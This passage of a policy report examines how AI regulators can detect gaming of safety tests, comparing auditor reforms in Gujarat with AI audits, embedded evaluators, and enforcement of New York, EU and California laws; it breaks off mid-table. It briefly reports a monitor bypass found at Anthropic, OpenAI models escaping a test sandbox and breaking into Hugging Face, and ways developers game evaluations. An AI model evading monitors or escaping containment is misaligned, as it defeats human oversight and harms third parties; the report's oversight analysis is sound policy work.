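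Car buyers had little reason to complain about gaming. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, it made the emissions limit cheaper to meet, which lowered car prices by more than the misleading fuel figures cost buyers. The extra emissions harmed everyone else. Customers of an AI company could similarly benefit from a cheaper model that had passed a gamed test while other people bore most of the risk, so a regulator cannot rely on customers to expose gaming.

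AI developers can use similar tricks. They can train a model on questions like those in the test, or submit it with stricter filters than customers will get. They can also change the product afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a software update months later. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving an AI system a new tool or relaxing one of its filters can change the risk considerably, even if the model itself stays the same.

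### Auditors in Gujarat

The facilities that tested Europe's cars depended on carmakers for their income. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers measured what happens when a regulator ends that kind of dependence. They worked with the same pollution regulator whose extra inspections achieved little in the study described earlier.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times to measure emissions. Originally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore presumably skipped some of the measurements they reported.

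Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The regulator and the researchers changed the system for a randomly chosen half of them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
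- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit for 73% of plants, while only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

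The new system cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so attracting better auditors can't fully explain the improvement.

Plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

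The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state. Harvard's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* says the new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

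### Developers, private auditors and governments as testers

Under the Illinois AI law, developers hire and pay their own auditors, which was part of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Even if its fee does not depend on the findings, an auditor may fear that a harsh report will lose it next year's contract.

Suppose a harsh report would cost the auditor $15 million in future work. The regulator rechecks one audit in five, and a recheck exposes a softened report half the time, so the chance of exposure is 10%. An auditor that cares only about money will be honest only if exposure would cost it more than $150 million. If the regulator assigns auditors rather than letting firms choose them, auditors no longer lose work by writing harsh reports, and a much smaller penalty is enough to keep them honest.

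A legislature can also leave testing to the developer or give it to a government body. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, may come from a private organisation or a government.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Skill | Secrecy | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Very low | Knows its own systems best | Few leaks, but outsiders learn little | Can test all the time |
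| Licensed private body | Set by contract or law | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Varies; can specialise | Needs confidentiality agreements | Few qualified organisations |
| Government | Set by its legal powers | No income from developers, but political pressure | Knows classified threats; must compete for staff | Can handle classified information | Depends on its budget |
| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's | At risk from daily contact | Grows as they learn the company's systems | Material can stay on site, but they see more of it | Needs a team for each developer |

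Honest developers can still miss problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviews its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power. The company has acknowledged that it missed some problematic tasks before training began, and that it has not measured how well its reviews work. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

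Private testers are more independent, but usually see much less. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most had no more access than an ordinary user. Those with more access worked under contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they relied on the developer's goodwill for that access and sometimes for money.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed grading audits on four levels, by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level, which matched the best practice of the time, as a baseline for frontier developers. The most advanced companies should soon reach the next level, which requires deeper access and a review of the whole company. The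 top two levels are not yet feasible.

They also want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would accredit auditors and remove bad ones. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and Gujarat's central fund is an obvious candidate. New York already charges large developers for the costs of its AI office, and a similar levy could pay for audits.

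Random assignment and rechecks would be harder to run for AI than for smoke emissions. If only two auditors are qualified, random assignment changes little, because developers could win favor with both. Competent testers may also get different results because they use different methods to attack a model. A fair recheck therefore has to repeat the original test on the same version of the model, with the same tools and settings, before the regulator blames the auditor for any difference.

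Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise, staff and speed. But governments can legally compel access, and some tests require secret knowledge about weapons. In pilot projects, British and American government institutes have had deeper access than most private testers, including to models' written reasoning and to internal documents. It would be sensible for private bodies to do most of the routine testing, and for a government team to recheck some of it and handle the classified tests.

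### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access similar to that of employees who assess the same risks. They can test internal systems, question staff and compare the company's documents with what they observe. This matters most for models that a company uses internally, where the danger depends on what the models can access and who monitors them.

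In March 2026 an evaluator from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the software stopped monitoring it. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An outside test of the finished model would probably have missed it.

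METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how models had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except an agreed description of the terms and scope of their work.

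Both visits were short, and both companies had agreed to them, so they provide little evidence of how embedding would work at a developer with something to hide. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's also promised ongoing access. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. Serious problems that the company left unresolved would go to its board and, in the worst cases, to the government.

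Embedding can protect secrets better than remote testing, because evaluators can use the company's computers on its premises and take little away. But they may overhear discussions unrelated to their work. A waiting period before they can join a rival reduces the risk that they take this knowledge with them. A similar wait before they can join the company they assessed reduces the temptation to please a future employer. Evaluators may still grow too friendly with the people they see every day, so their organisation should rotate them or have colleagues elsewhere review their findings.

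Staffing is likely to be the main constraint. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Placing two evaluators at each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would take 24 people, but two could not keep up with a company that runs thousands of agents and changes its systems every week. A regulator with few evaluators could place them at the companies with the most dangerous internal models and make unannounced visits to the rest.

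A voluntary system also lets the most secretive company refuse evaluation. Charnock and colleagues note that participating companies accept legal and reputational risks that others avoid. Their paper discusses exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. A legal duty to admit evaluators, with no exit clause, would prevent both refusal and withdrawal.

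### What outside tests alone can achieve

A regulator without inside access has to judge a product by its answers. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when such a regulator can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market without driving out any compliant one. In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter, and its test results determine how much it may earn. A provider that knows its model is non-compliant expects to earn less than the fee, so it stays out.

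Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can sort providers perfectly only if every random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. If the rule also meets a technical condition about borderline cases, a perfect scheme exists. A rule that sets one minimum for average accuracy meets the mixture condition, but a checklist of separate tests often does not, even if each test would work well on its own.

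Suppose a product must refuse at least 90% of dangerous requests about biology and 90% of those about cyberattacks. Model A refuses 99% of the biology requests and 85% of the cyber requests, and model B does the reverse. Each model fails on its own, but a provider that sends each request to A or B at random will refuse 92% of both kinds and pass without improving either model.

The 92% figure can also be misleading. If each model always gives the same answer to the same request, someone who keeps repeating a request will eventually reach both models. At least 15% of dangerous requests in each field would then succeed, compared with 8% in the test.

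From these results, the regulator cannot tell the mixture from an honest provider's single model that refuses 92% of both kinds. It could require the two refusal rates to average at least 95%. A model that refuses everything in one field but just under 90% in the other averages just under 95%, so no failing model or mixture of failing models could pass. But the honest provider at 92% would then fail too. Singh and colleagues make the general point that a rule strict enough to exclude every mixture of bad models may also exclude some good ones.

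They also simulated a provider that mixed three prohibited models in equal shares. The provider got a licence from a regulator that compared the results with each prohibited model separately, but not from one that also ruled out mixtures of the three.

The proof assumes that providers know how good their models are and care only about expected profit, and it applies only to regulators that rely on outside evidence. An evaluator who can see how a product distributes requests can test A and B separately, fail both and still approve the honest provider. AI companies have ordinary reasons to use several models in one product, such as saving money on easy questions, so a regulator should always ask which models a product uses and how it chooses between them.

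### Signs that firms are gaming a test

A regulator can look for the signs below, though any one may have an innocent explanation. Results just inside a limit, for instance, may come from honest firms that spend no more on safety than they have to. When several signs appear together, the regulator should have a different tester repeat the test. In Gujarat, it took repeat measurements to show that the auditors were making readings up.

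- Many results fall just on the passing side of the limit, and very few just on the other side.
- Test scores improve from year to year, but incidents and safeguard failures in ordinary use do not decline.
- A second tester gets clearly worse results from the same version of the product.
- Scores drop when the tester rewords the questions, adds new ones or arrives unannounced.
- The version under test has different filters, tools or settings from the one that customers or staff use.
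- The developer makes significant changes soon after passing.
- Audits cost less than the work they are supposed to involve.
- Developers drop auditors who report problems, and the auditors who rarely find any gain clients.
- The developer offers its best-behaved product for testing and keeps evaluators away from its internal models.
- The developer often refuses access or removes passages from reports without giving a specific reason.

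## Compliance with AI laws so far, and the fines and inspections behind them

Regulators can look for gaming only once firms have begun to comply, and most AI laws are too new for that. The New York and Illinois laws on frontier models have no compliance record because their duties start in 2027. California's law is eleven months old, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models for four months. New York City's rule on hiring algorithms, a much narrower law that took effect in July 2023, has the longest record.

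### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool each year for racial and gender bias, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The fine for a breach is $500 to $1,500 a day.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports how 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents in autumn 2023, as a job applicant would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its pages on two job sites, and the researchers then checked the results. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit, or about 5%.

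Nobody outside these 267 companies knows how many of them used a tool that the law covers, so the 14 audits don't establish a compliance rate of 5%. The rate would be 70% if only 20 companies used such a tool, and 7% if 200 did. The researchers call this problem "null compliance", because a missing document doesn't show whether an employer broke the law.

They list seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, or may email its notices to applicants, and neither is a breach. It may have put the documents where students could not find them in half an hour. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Or it may have concluded that the law does not cover its tool.

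The last explanation matters most because employers make that decision themselves. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight they say their recruiters give the score. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, which is a simple way to avoid the law. The 23 may not be typical, since an employer that believes it is exempt has less reason to ignore such a letter.

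The results of the audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Each audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8, and American regulators treat anything lower as a warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, possibly most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

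Those clients had a financial reason, because publishing a bad audit result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue under federal discrimination law. The city's law does not forbid a biased tool, so an employer can satisfy the city by publishing the bad result. *Null Compliance* calculates that a single breach lasting a whole year would cost at most $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost much more. If, for example, an audit costs $20,000 and publishing a bad result adds $1 million in expected legal costs, even a certain fine at the maximum would be too small to make the employer publish.

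Public audits have remained rare. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find from July 2023 to November 2024.

### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

In an audit published in December 2025, New York State's comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the published audits of 32 companies, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found only one.

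These companies had published something. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city took their names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The city therefore looked for breaches among the employers that had made the most visible effort to comply. The 17 concerned matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and how the employer had posted the results.

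The city relied mainly on complaints to find other violators, but the complaint system barely worked. When the auditors made test complaints to the city's public helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a helpline that worked perfectly would have received few real complaints, because applicants seldom know that software has scored them, so a small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

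The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches without them, and it did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors found.

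Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more. *Null Compliance* says it has no power to investigate proactively or demand documents, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. Both could be partly right, since the department may be free to examine published audits but unable to demand unpublished ones. DLA Piper, a law firm, and Timko and Schmidt's employer, which offers help with these audits, both stand to gain from alarming employers. But the figures come from the comptroller, and the department's reply disputes the overall picture more than the details.

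### The EU's first requests for information

Within a month of gaining powers over general-purpose models, the European Commission's AI Office used them to send two sets of formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety and security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

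The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office about compliance. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely because the 29th was a Saturday and Mätzler represents providers of general-purpose AI models.

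The figure of "more than 30" is the closest thing so far to an official count of apparent breaches of an AI law. The duty to publish a summary had applied for a year, and an official can see at once whether a company has published one. But the figure leaves out companies that had no summary and were already talking to the Office, so the full total may be higher. A recipient may also argue that the rule doesn't cover its model. Nobody can calculate a rate of apparent breaches without knowing how many providers the duty covers.

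Unlike the researchers' letters to New York employers, the requests have legal force. According to Mondaq, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) of the University of Passau looked for the effects of the EU's law among a much larger group of developers. They studied Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, datasets and small applications, where most entries come with a page of documentation called a card. In September 2026 they collected about 4.2 million cards and searched them for the Act's name and number. Two people then read the matches and removed the false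 ones, many of which were about Arosi, a language whose code is "aia".

Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, mentioned the Act. About four in five of those contained a short statement on compliance or responsibility, for example that the model complied or that European users had to make sure their own use was legal. Few described how the developer had complied. Nine contained a statement that the Act did not apply. One of these described 10^23 operations as a limit set by the Act, although that figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

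This is an even weaker measure of compliance than the New York search. Most of those millions of entries are datasets, demonstrations or small adaptations of someone else's model, and the duties for general-purpose models probably apply to few of them. Openly licensed models without systemic risk need only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. A developer can also meet its duties without mentioning the Act on the model's card. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues accept that silence does not prove a breach, but they contrast it with how common statements about compliance with the EU's data protection law are.

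Users of the site have done little to police it. The researchers found 15 discussions in which someone alleged a breach of the Act. One person started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three of the ten. Counting complaints would therefore be a poor way for a regulator to measure compliance.

### California's first year

In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 AI companies in a recent Stanford study regularly reported incidents, and that average transparency scores had fallen over the previous year.

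It is unclear how much has changed since then. The most thorough assessment is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Marta Ziosi and a dozen co-authors wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, and call it a "critical first step". They conclude that California must build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Their summary covers how to implement the law and does not rate individual companies' compliance.

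According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports on safety incidents from January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. These will be the first official figures, but they will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers will not learn which developer reported what. A low number of incidents could mean safe models, poor reporting or a narrow definition of an incident.

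The first public accusation came in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. Its published framework required extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

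OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods. Based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, it had concluded that this model could not, though it conceded that it had no definitive test. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the world rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

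Outsiders cannot determine whether the model had the ability in question without the company's internal test results. The argument over the wording shows a weakness in letting companies write their own standards. Violations of precise commitments are easier to catch than violations of vague ones, so the law gives every developer a reason to be vague. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. Its penalty section has no such excuse for failing to follow the framework, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant.

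California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted more openly over the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and whether it should be held legally accountable. The document refers to "California laws" in general and does not mention SB 53.

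OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The company said it had strengthened the safeguards on its research systems, notified the organisations affected, published its findings and continued a wider review of what its models had done. That review had already led it to disclose that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with two federal agencies' websites.

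SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the law defines a critical safety incident as narrowly as the New York and Illinois laws do, so the definition might not cover a model that breaks into another company but hurts nobody. Ziosi and colleagues presumably have this sort of gap in mind when they ask for better reporting of serious incidents.

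Other authorities have also acted without waiting for AI-specific laws. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies and that 15 states, led by Iowa, have questioned OpenAI about the break-in. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging deceptive practices that include hiding serious risks of ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). These cases show that developers face legal risks beyond the penalties in SB 53, but they offer little guidance on what that law requires.

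### Whether the fines are large enough

SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, but the legislature cut the maximum, along with several other provisions, to reduce opposition. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

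Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs 5 million dollars or euros. A company that cares only about money would then benefit from complying if its chance of being fined were at least 5 million divided by the maximum fine.

| Law and company | Maximum fine | Chance of sanction needed |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 as passed | $1 million | None is high enough |
| California, earlier version of SB 53 | $10 million | 50% |
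| EU, turnover of €100 million | €15 million | 33% |
| EU, turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | 8.3% |
| EU, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | 0.83% |

California's fine is too small to deter breaches by itself, even if the state catches and punishes every one. For the largest company in the table, the EU's fine is enough if the chance of a sanction is just under 1 in 100. The EU's rule is much weaker against small companies. The maximum stays at €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million, and a company in financial trouble may not be able to pay that.

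Two features of the Californian law make the comparison less one-sided. The fine applies to each violation, so a developer that breaks several duties could pay several million dollars. The penalty section also leaves open how to count a breach that lasts for months. But it would take more than five violations to outweigh the $5 million even if punishment were certain, and more than 25 if the chance of punishment were 20%.

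Compliance may also cost far less than $5 million, because a developer can change its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a promised test proves expensive, the developer can rewrite the promise, paying only legal fees and facing a little embarrassment. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made a similar point when he called the law's requirements a very low floor. A $1 million fine may well stop a developer from ignoring its framework, but the developer can still weaken the framework first without being fined.

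The EU's figures are maximums too. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach, and a first fine could be much smaller. If it fined the company with €20 billion in turnover a tenth of the maximum, or €60 million, the chance of a sanction would have to be 8.3% rather than 0.83%.

Documents and routine tests might cost a developer €5 million, but if the tests reveal a serious problem, the developer may have to postpone a release, which could cost far more. If each day of delay costs €10 million, a 30-day postponement costs €300 million, and the EU's maximum fine makes that postponement worthwhile only if the chance of a sanction is at least 50%. A 60-day postponement costs as much as the maximum fine. The EU's penalties therefore look strong enough to make a large company write its reports and run its tests, but not necessarily to make it hold back a valuable model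 when the results are bad.

### Orders to withdraw a model and bad publicity

For that decision, the power to take a model off the market is more useful than a fine. The AI Office can require a provider to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Suppose a model brings in €2 billion a year from European customers. Keeping it off the market for three months would cost the provider about €500 million in revenue, nearly as much as the maximum fine in the example. Unlike a fine, the order would also stop the harm, at least in Europe.

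Regulators can find it hard to restrict a model because doing so also punishes its customers. A hospital or bank that has built its software on the model would have to replace it at short notice. Officials may therefore save the power for extreme cases, as Gujarat's pollution regulator did with its costliest penalties, and providers with less serious breaches would then have little to fear from it. Narrower orders, such as switching off one dangerous function or barring new customers, would be more credible threats. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

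California's law relies heavily on publicity, which costs the state almost nothing. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had to publish a framework and a report on the model, and OpenAI responded publicly almost immediately. A company that sells to cautious businesses or is trying to recruit safety researchers can lose more from such an accusation than from a $1 million fine.

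But relying on embarrassment had limits in New York City, where employers could avoid bad publicity by not publishing, and those with the worst results had the strongest reason not to publish. Publicity works better when someone can tell that a document is missing. This is easier under SB 53, because there are few frontier developers and most of their releases are news. SB 53 has the same weakness as the New York law for models that a company uses only internally. The legislature removed the duty to publish risk assessments for those models, and developers now send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

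The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety requests, so their customers cannot react. Confidentiality is fair to a company that may have done nothing wrong, and it may produce franker answers. Once the Commission has established a breach, though, naming the company adds to the penalty at no cost to the Commission.

### Whistleblowers

Employees are likely to know about a breach long before a regulator does. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Earlier versions of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement.

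*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that limited which whistleblowers qualify for protection. SB 53's own protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors lost their protection entirely. An engineer who prepares training data and learns that the company skipped a promised test is probably not covered.

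That engineer would have some protection, because a general Californian law bars employers from retaliating against any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. But an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule has much less protection, and in a field with so few detailed rules, that could be the most important kind of report. SB 53 does protect the safety staff it covers when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can sue if the company retaliates, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue over the breach itself.

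The state is more likely to learn of a breach when more of the employees who know about it have legal protection. Suppose ten employees know about a breach, each has a 5% chance of reporting it, and the state has a 5% chance of finding it without them. If all ten are protected and decide independently, the chance that the state finds out is about 43%. If only three are protected and the other seven stay silent, it falls to about 19%. In reality colleagues talk to each other, so one person's courage or fear can influence whether the others report.

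Either figure would be far more than enough to justify spending €5 million on compliance under the EU's €600 million maximum fine, but not under California's $1 million maximum. Whistleblowers raise the chance of detection, but they cannot make up for a fine smaller than the cost of complying. They can still do a great deal of good in California by starting an investigation under another law or making the breach public.

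In the EU, the AI Office takes reports from whistleblowers and from companies that build on another company's model. Those companies are a useful source because they test the model in their own products and notice when its documentation is wrong. But some will hesitate to complain because they are the developer's customers and may depend on the model.

### What regulators are able to check

The chance of a sanction depends on whether officials can recognise a breach. In New York City, the department found one problem where the state's auditors found at least 17. If all 17 were real and the city's one was among them, the department detected about 6% of the problems in documents it had already collected. At that rate, even an employer certain of a review would have saved money by complying only if it expected a fine of more than about 17 times the cost of compliance. The department had not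 followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so it could have fixed part of the problem without extra spending.

Duties in frontier AI laws range from very easy to very hard to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework or a training-data summary, but an official may need the training data itself to judge whether the summary is accurate. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain that examining the finished model reveals little, because a model can learn from a document without ever repeating it. They suggest that people who know the truth, such as data workers and the companies that sold the data, may have to push for such claims to be checked.

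This difference can encourage companies to publish a false summary rather than none. Suppose a provider with €100 million in turnover faces a €15 million fine for either violation, and the AI Office detects 90% of missing summaries but only 5% of false ones. The expected penalty is €13.5 million for publishing nothing and €750,000 for publishing something false. If the office pursues only missing summaries, more companies will publish them, but the summaries won't necessarily be more accurate. The office should check at least a few of them against the underlying records.

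The same applies to safety duties, which are even harder to check. An official can confirm from a report that a developer ran a test, but judging whether the test was any good requires knowing how the developer prompted the model, which tools the model had and what the testers left out. An expert needed three weeks inside Anthropic to uncover the flaw that METR found in the company's monitoring software. SB 53 doesn't set up such visits, and its incident reports go to an emergency-management agency that usually handles fires, floods and earthquakes.

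| Law | Easy to check | Hard to check | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Whether a published audit is complete | Whether an employer without one uses a covered tool | City consumer and worker protection department, mostly after complaints |
| California, SB 53 | Whether a framework and a report for each release exist | Whether the developer followed its framework, especially for internal models | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
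| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Whether a training-data summary exists | Whether the summary is true and the safety tests were adequate | AI Office, which can evaluate models |

By a rough calculation, a regulator would need far more staff to evaluate models than to handle requests for information. If dealing with each of 30 answers to such requests takes two person-weeks, the total is 60 person-weeks, or little more than one official's working year. Suppose a proper evaluation of a model takes four specialists three months, or one person-year. Evaluating one model a year from each of the 12 developers that had passed 10^25 operations by mid-2025 would then take 12 specialists, and evaluating all 32 new models forecast for 2026 would take 32. Even 32 is a small staff for a government agency, so finding people with the right skills is a bigger problem than the number needed.

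These experts are scarce, and AI companies want them too. For example, Ziosi and colleagues note that one writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The AI Office has an expert panel and has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. A state that cannot match the companies' salaries could borrow experts for a few weeks at a time, or pay for them with a levy on developers, as New York plans to do for its new office.

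California could also make more use of the documents it already has a claim to. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted versions for five years. The attorney general could request these versions from a few developers each year, chosen partly at random, and have a technical expert compare them with the companies' internal test records. Several authorities are now asking OpenAI about the same break-in, and each needs someone who can understand the answers. Sharing one technical team would cost them less than hiring several, and OpenAI would have to explain its systems only once.

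## When firms relocate, withhold products or pass the burden on

A firm can also weaken the protection a rule provides without breaking the rule, by leaving the safety work to another company, keeping its product out of the country or moving an activity abroad.

### A safety floor for the developer, the specialist or both

Many AI products are built by two companies. One develops a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for users such as hospitals or law firms. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies.

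The regulator first announces the minimum levels, and the two companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe and how capable to make its model. Finally, the specialist decides how much to improve it. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters and customers pay for it. If the developer raises the model's safety to a and the specialist raises it to b, revenue is b. The developer's cost is a² and the specialist's is (b − a)², so each further improvement costs more than the last.

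Suppose there is no rule and the companies split the revenue equally. The specialist earns half a unit for each unit of safety it adds, so it stops at 0.25 because adding more would cost more than it brings in. The developer stops at 0.25 for the same reason, so the final product has a safety level of 0.5. Each company makes a profit of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, which is less safe than it already is, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 wherever it starts. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist has to spend 0.49², or 0.2401, to earn 0.245, and it goes ahead because that still leaves a tiny profit. The developer earns 0.245 at no cost, and the final product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

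With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and a floor just above 0.375 lowers safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved, so it does not change its behavior. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for several floors.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
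|---|---|---|---|---|---|
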